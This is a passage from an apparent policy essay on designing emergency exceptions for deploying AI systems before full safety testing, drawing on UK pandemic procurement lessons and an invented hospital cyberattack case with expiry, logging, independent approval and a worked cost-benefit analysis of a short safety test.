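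His model requires officials to confess and the public to be able to respond. In 2020 Matt Hancock came close to acting first and answering afterwards when he chose to deal with legal problems later, but contract notices were late, so there was no prompt confession. A private AI developer has no electorate to answer to, and people harmed by a faulty model may never learn that somebody skipped a test.

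Ackerman (2004) argues in *The Emergency Constitution* that emergency powers should be designed before an emergency. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he rejects strict protection of all rights at all times because he thinks politicians would ignore it to reassure a frightened public. He would allow short-term measures but prohibit many extreme ones. A version of the proposal in *The American Prospect* lets the president act alone for a week or two. A majority of both houses of Congress can then extend the powers for two months. The next two-month extension needs 60% support, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

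Under such a timetable, a minority can end a power while the danger continues. If Britain had applied it to powers adopted on 25 March 2020, the 80% requirement would have begun by early October, before the winter wave. Just over a fifth of legislators could then have ended measures that everyone else thought necessary. Ackerman had terrorist attacks in mind, though, and says he is not attached to the exact numbers. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) make a more basic objection to the debate's talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of peril.

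In *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) argue for giving the executive wide latitude. They think the government should weigh harms and benefits as it ordinarily does, and that judges should not second-guess its security policy. According to a review from the Brennan Center, they reject three common worries about emergency powers: that governments panic, that minorities bear the burden, and that each crisis permanently enlarges the executive. Most of the pandemic exceptions ended, which gives them some support on the last point.

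But a cost-benefit analysis depends on the information and motives of whoever does it. In 2020 British officials had good reason to buy well, but they lacked reliable figures for how much protective equipment the country held. A company that wants to release a model also has a conflict of interest, because it gains the revenue while other people may bear much of the harm. If courts and auditors defer to the company, nobody independent checks its analysis.

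A break-glass procedure should let someone on duty act quickly, and should make each renewal harder to obtain than the last. Anyone who goes beyond the procedure in an emergency it does not cover should admit this at once.

Whichever theory is right, it also makes sense to prepare early because it takes months to train testers, build automatic logs and negotiate contracts that let a customer switch a model off. Hallett makes a similar point about legislation, which would take valuable time to draft during an emergency. She recommends that the UK's governments publish simplified emergency regulations for healthcare equipment in advance, which they could adapt and pass into law when a pandemic begins.

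### An invented case: a hospital network under attack

Suppose criminals have broken into a hospital network's computers. Staff have gone back to paper records and are cancelling operations. A supplier offers an AI defence system that can disconnect infected machines within seconds, much faster than staff can. The full safety tests will take another 20 days, and until they are finished, nobody knows whether the system might mistake working equipment for an infected machine and cut off the monitors in intensive care.

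The network's managers want to switch the system on today. They could have agreed the following procedure with a regulator before the attack. The time limits are illustrative.

| Part | Rule in this case | Delay before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Factual trigger | Staff at two or more hospitals cannot open patient records because of an attack | Minutes |
| Narrow scope | One version of the system, on office computers and servers only | About an hour |
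| Checks nobody can waive | A three-day safety test and a working off switch | Three days |
| Decider who does not benefit | The regulator's duty officer | Up to four hours after the test |
| Automatic logging and notice | Switching the system on creates a record and alerts the regulator | Seconds |
| Expiry by default | Permission ends after seven days unless renewed | None |
| Reserved testing staff | Testers start the same day | None, but a queue could add days |
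| Review by a fixed date | An outside reviewer reports within 30 days of first use | None |
| Consequences | Withdrawal, deletion of outputs and loss of part of the fee | None |

The three-day test causes nearly all of the delay. Most of the other parts require money or effort but add little time at the start.

### Trigger and scope

A good trigger is a fact that people with opposing interests would accept. In December 2020, according to Hallett, the Cabinet Office was encouraging NHS Test and Trace to shrink its operations, and the Prime Minister's office was encouraging it to expand them because of a new variant. A trigger based on a measurement, such as the share of laboratory capacity in use, would have given both offices the same fact to start from.

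No list of facts will cover every emergency. An attacker might alter patients' records instead of blocking access to them, and the trigger in the table would miss that. The procedure could therefore let two named officials declare an unlisted emergency for 24 hours. They could start the safety test during that time, but they would need the duty officer's agreement to go further.

The Army's work on protective equipment shows the value of a narrow scope. In March 2020 the head of Supply Chain Coordination Ltd at first envisaged the Army running distribution alone. This could have taken 5,000 to 8,000 soldiers, and the Army might have needed 18 months to two years to withdraw. Instead, officials set clear limits on its role and a private logistics company ran the warehouses, so the Army avoided a long commitment.

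In the hospital case, the permission covers one version of the defence system and excludes bedside equipment. The supplier may add newly discovered viruses to the system's watch list, because the system would be of little use if it could not be updated for new threats. The supplier needs a new decision to change the underlying model. Staff will have to protect bedside equipment by slower means, so the narrow scope makes the response somewhat slower where the attack may be most dangerous.

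### Checks that nobody can waive

Hallett concludes that even in a pandemic, regulators must remain the independent judges of "minimum, non-negotiable safety standards". Her best example is the Ventilator Challenge, in which the MHRA advised engineers early but kept the power to refuse their machines. The MHRA had set up a dedicated team three days before the Prime Minister appealed to industry. Lord Deighton, who led the buying of protective equipment from April, said of safety checks that "we still needed deliberate but we didn't need slow".

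A minimum standard has to be short enough to test quickly. The ordinary rules for masks do not distinguish between particles from a patient, flour in a bakery and dust on a building site. Hallett wants the emergency regulations to focus on how health and care staff would use the equipment in a pandemic, and to come with a buyer's guide that non-specialists can follow. Wales introduced such a guide in June 2020, with pictures showing how to recognise a forged certificate.

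The hospital's three-day test should likewise cover only what could seriously hurt patients or help the attackers. Testers would use a copy of the network to check whether the system ever disconnects clinical equipment, whether staff can override it within a minute, whether it sends patients' records outside the hospital, and what it does if the attackers cut its connection to the supplier. They can leave checking its reports to managers until the full tests.

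This plan works only if testers are available. During the pandemic the UK's testing laboratories took on staff and worked longer hours, but they could not sustain this, and accrediting new laboratories would have taken too long. Hallett wants extra testing capacity. She also wants each central purchasing body for healthcare to train at least 20% of its staff in emergency buying, with yearly refresher courses, and the UK's governments to keep a list of approved outside specialists. A hospital network could similarly pay a testing company to stay on call and keep an up-to-date copy of its systems ready.

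### A decider who does not benefit

Somebody outside the network should make the decision, rather than the hospital's head of security, who wants the attack to stop, or the supplier, who wants a sale. The procedure has to name the decision-maker's organisation beforehand.

British regulators struggled to agree on how to classify even aprons. In May 2020 a joint committee classed them as medical devices, but in August two regulators agreed that they were protective equipment. By then, one regulator had written an eight-page discussion paper called "Aprons are they PPE?". At first, manufacturers did not know which specification to follow. An AI defence system in a hospital could interest the regulators of medical devices, data protection and computer security, so they should settle before an attack which of them is in charge.

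The person who decides also needs protection from lobbying. More than half of the people who referred suppliers to the High Priority Lane and gave relevant evidence to the Inquiry had contacted officials for updates. In Recommendation 10 of her report, Hallett rules out any future priority lane and calls for officials to assess every offer of healthcare equipment against objective criteria. Elsewhere she suggests sending all suppliers a standard reply that directs them to one portal and tells them not to chase officials. In the hospital case, the duty officer would see the testers' results but would not take calls from the supplier.

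Under Recommendation 10, health departments should also agree with their finance ministries, before a pandemic, how they will scrutinise and approve emergency spending. Approval of an AI system needs a similar agreement, so that the duty officer has time to ask questions, gets relevant information and can realistically refuse. The officer should also be able to approve part of a request, such as letting the system flag infected machines while a person disconnects them.

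If the officer does not answer within four hours, the request should pass to a second named officer. If silence counted as consent, a short-staffed regulator could end up approving requests that nobody had reviewed. Article 46 of the EU's AI Act sets no such deadline.

An independent decider may be too cautious, however. People will blame the duty officer if the system cuts off a monitor, but few will trace a cancelled operation to a slow approval. The officer should therefore have to record the estimated harm from waiting alongside the estimated harm from a fault. This will not remove the bias, but it will let a reviewer see both figures.

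### Records that make themselves

Hallett says in Recommendation 10 that any central purchasing platform must collect contract information automatically and reduce the work of publishing it, to prevent another backlog of contract notices. A shared website alone was not enough to get Scotland's notices published on time.

An AI system can record its own activation. The hospital's defence system would start only with a digital key from the duty officer. Using the key would log the system's version, the hospitals covered, the trigger, the names of those who requested and approved its use, and the expiry time. The regulator would get this record immediately. The public should get a summary later, within 30 days, because publishing details during the attack could help the criminals.

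Recommendation 10 would also make buyers publish notices no matter where the supplier is based. This would close the gap that kept a Chinese manufacturer's name out of the notice for the largest Welsh contract. An AI contract notice should name the developer of the underlying model as well as any local company that resells it. Otherwise, hospitals using the same model under another brand may not realise that a reported fault affects them.

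Ward staff also need to be able to report problems. Rosemary Gallagher of the Royal College of Nursing told the Inquiry that nurses had to report unsafe protective equipment through several routes, which took a lot of time, and that "they rarely heard anything back". Hospital staff should have one number to call if the defence system disconnects something they need, and the person who answers should be able to reconnect it.

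### Ending the exception

The expiry date in the UK's Coronavirus Act ended more powers than Parliament's votes did, which is a good argument for making expiry the default. In the hospital case, the permission lasts seven days. The system starts on day three and the full tests finish on day 20, so two renewals should be enough.

If the tests overrun, each further renewal should need one more approver than the last, a small-scale version of Ackerman's growing majorities. If a single approver decides each renewal and agrees 90% of the time, an exception lasts ten periods on average. If the first renewal needs one approver, the second two, the third three and so on, and they all judge independently, the average falls to about four periods. The reduction would be smaller in practice because approvers influence one another.

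When the permission expires, the system should go back to flagging suspicious machines for a person to disconnect, rather than shut down in the middle of an attack. Defence would be slower, but patients would still have some protection if somebody missed a deadline.

The review also needs a deadline, or it may take as long as the Covid-19 Inquiry. In the hospital case, an outside reviewer would have 30 days to establish whether the trigger was real, whether the system worked, and whether the network could have tested it earlier. The review takes some staff away from repairing the damage, so the first report should be short.

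Failing a review must have consequences. When the Treasury refused retrospective approval for pandemic spending, the health department still received the money. The hospital's contract should state in advance that if the system fails the full tests, the network will withdraw it and keep part of the fee, and the supplier will delete the patient data it received and anything it derived from them.

The reviewer should keep a sealed copy of the system's outputs as evidence, and the network should keep any list of infected machines that its own staff have confirmed. No one should be punished for an honest mistake in a recorded use, but anyone who hides a use or keeps the system running past its expiry should be.

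### Whether the three-day test is worth the delay

Suppose the defence system saves the hospital network £2 million a day by preventing further damage and cancelled operations. There is a 10% chance that it has a serious fault, which would cost £300 million. All results below are relative to waiting for the full tests.

If the network skips all tests, it gains 20 days of protection worth £40 million. The expected cost of a fault is 10% of £300 million, or £30 million, so the net gain is £10 million.

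Now suppose that a three-day test catches 60% of serious faults. It has a 6% chance (10% × 60%) of finding one, in which case the network waits for the full tests. In the other 94% of cases, the network gains 17 days of protection, worth £34 million. The remaining 4% chance of an undetected fault has an expected cost of £12 million. The net gain is 0.94 × £34 million − £12 million, or about £20 million.

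The short test therefore doubles the expected gain, even though it gives up three days of protection. It also cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 4%, which matters to a network that might not survive a loss of £300 million.

The result assumes that the daily benefit is constant, that a faulty system provides it too, and that a fault does the same harm whether the system runs for 17 days or 20. It also assumes that the short test is free and never rejects a sound system, and that the full tests catch every fault. Even if the short test wrongly rejected up to about a third of sound systems, using it would still be better than skipping it.

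More generally, let *b* be the daily benefit, *T* the number of days until the full tests finish, and *d* the length of the short test. Let *p* be the probability of a serious fault, *H* its cost and *c* the share of faults that the short test catches. Testing is better than skipping when

*pc*[*H* − *b*(*T* − *d*)] > *bd*.

The left-hand side is the chance of catching a fault multiplied by the net loss avoided, here 6% of £266 million, or about £16 million. The right-hand side is the benefit lost during the test, here £6 million. The length of the test matters because this calculation treats a fault as a single large loss, unlike the earlier one for hospital prediction tools, which treated harm as a daily amount.

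The answer changes if the estimates are far enough out. Each row below changes one figure and keeps the others as they were.

| Figure | Skip all tests | Use the three-day test | Wait for the full tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | Below 3.8% | 3.8% to 24% | Above 24% |
| Cost of a fault | Below £134 million | £134 million to £799 million | Above £799 million |
| Daily benefit | Above £4.5 million | £0.75 million to £4.5 million | Below £0.75 million |

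The chance of a fault is the hardest figure to estimate during an attack. A regulator could estimate it from how often similar systems have failed their full tests, although not every failure reveals a dangerous fault.

The network does better to skip the short test if the test catches fewer than about 23% of faults or its result takes more than about eight days to arrive. For example, if the testers cannot start for six days and the result arrives on day nine, the net gain from testing drops to £8.7 million, less than the £10 million from skipping.

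By this rough estimate, keeping testers on call raises the gain the network can expect from £10 million to about £20 million. If it expects one such emergency every ten years, it could spend up to about £1 million a year on reserved testers and still benefit overall.

Limiting the damage from a fault reduces the need for testing. Suppose the off switch and the narrow scope halve the cost of a fault to £150 million. Skipping the test then nets £25 million, and running it nets about £26 million. A network that can reverse the system's mistakes quickly has a much better case for starting at once. But someone must first test the off switch itself, so no one should be able to waive that check.

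### Whether people would follow the procedure

Plans often fail in a crisis, as Britain's plan for a shortage of protective equipment did. A hospital manager dealing with an attack at three in the morning may not even open the manual.

The procedure should therefore be safe when people forget it. The defence system cannot start without the key, and the permission lapses if nobody renews it. The manager only needs to remember whom to call. Hallett warns against emergency guidance that is too dense to use, and recommends including emergency buying in national pandemic exercises. A hospital exercise should include problems such as the first duty officer being unreachable or the supplier telephoning a minister.

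Some evidence suggests that preparation helps, since the MHRA's existing power to authorise unmarked devices proved easier to supervise than the improvised easements. But rehearsal cannot cover an emergency that nobody imagined, so Hallett's prepared rules need Gross's open admission as a fallback.

People may instead use the exception too readily, as staff did in the Norwegian hospitals. A hospital network that knows it can get a system approved in three days may stop planning for 20 days of tests.

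If the exception is very hard to obtain, managers might bypass it secretly or reclassify the system so that the rules no longer apply. It seems better to make the first seven days fairly easy to get and the renewals harder. The regulator should also publish how often each network uses the procedure. If a network needs it more than twice a year, the regulator should ask why. If the reason is that the ordinary tests are too slow, the regulator should shorten them for everyone.

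If the reviewer finds that the network could have finished the tests before the attack, the network's board should treat the rushed request as a failure of planning. The duty officer should still decide the request based on the present danger.

### When an emergency calls for tighter control

An attack that justifies switching on one AI system may also be a reason to restrict others. Suppose the hospital network also uses AI agents that book appointments and can edit patient records. The attackers could take control of these agents, so the network might suspend the agents' access on the same day it asks to use the defence system early.

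Recent proposals for AI emergencies mostly concern this kind of restriction. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) recommends preparing ways to shut models down, circuit breakers that interrupt a failing system, and tools for distributing repairs quickly. It also recommends giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response, and giving governments emergency powers with predefined triggers and democratic accountability. Countries would draft treaties in advance, including agreed limits on unacceptable risks, because a crisis may briefly make cooperation possible.

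They argue that crises weaken vetoes and shorten the time for decisions, so rules that were politically impossible can suddenly pass. But hurried rules may be bad ones. Their case studies, including the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattacks, suggest that governments respond best when they can build on existing institutions and expertise. Hallett makes much the same argument for drafting equipment regulations before the next pandemic.

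China has gone some way towards such a system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes official guidelines from September 2025 that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's general emergency law: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require developers to maintain safety frameworks as part of prevention and monitoring, so that stricter protections apply automatically when a model crosses a danger threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

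A break-glass procedure can conflict with such a framework, because it loosens a rule while the framework tightens rules in response to evidence of danger. If the three-day test showed that the hospital's defence system could also carry out sophisticated attacks, the developer's framework might require stronger security before anyone used the system. The duty officer should not be able to waive that requirement, because the harm could reach people far outside the hospitals.

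Governments also need to hear about an incident quickly to restrict a system in time. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models sets a deadline of two days for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even 24 hours is a long time when the hospital's defence system can disconnect a machine in seconds, so the hospital must be able to stop the system without waiting for a regulator.

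An order to shut down a model everywhere could disrupt any hospitals, banks and emergency services that depend on it. Officials may have to act without the usual consultation, as in the June 2026 order against Anthropic, but such an order should still have a factual trigger, a published reason and an expiry date. The expiry date would force the government to justify the order again once the immediate danger had passed.
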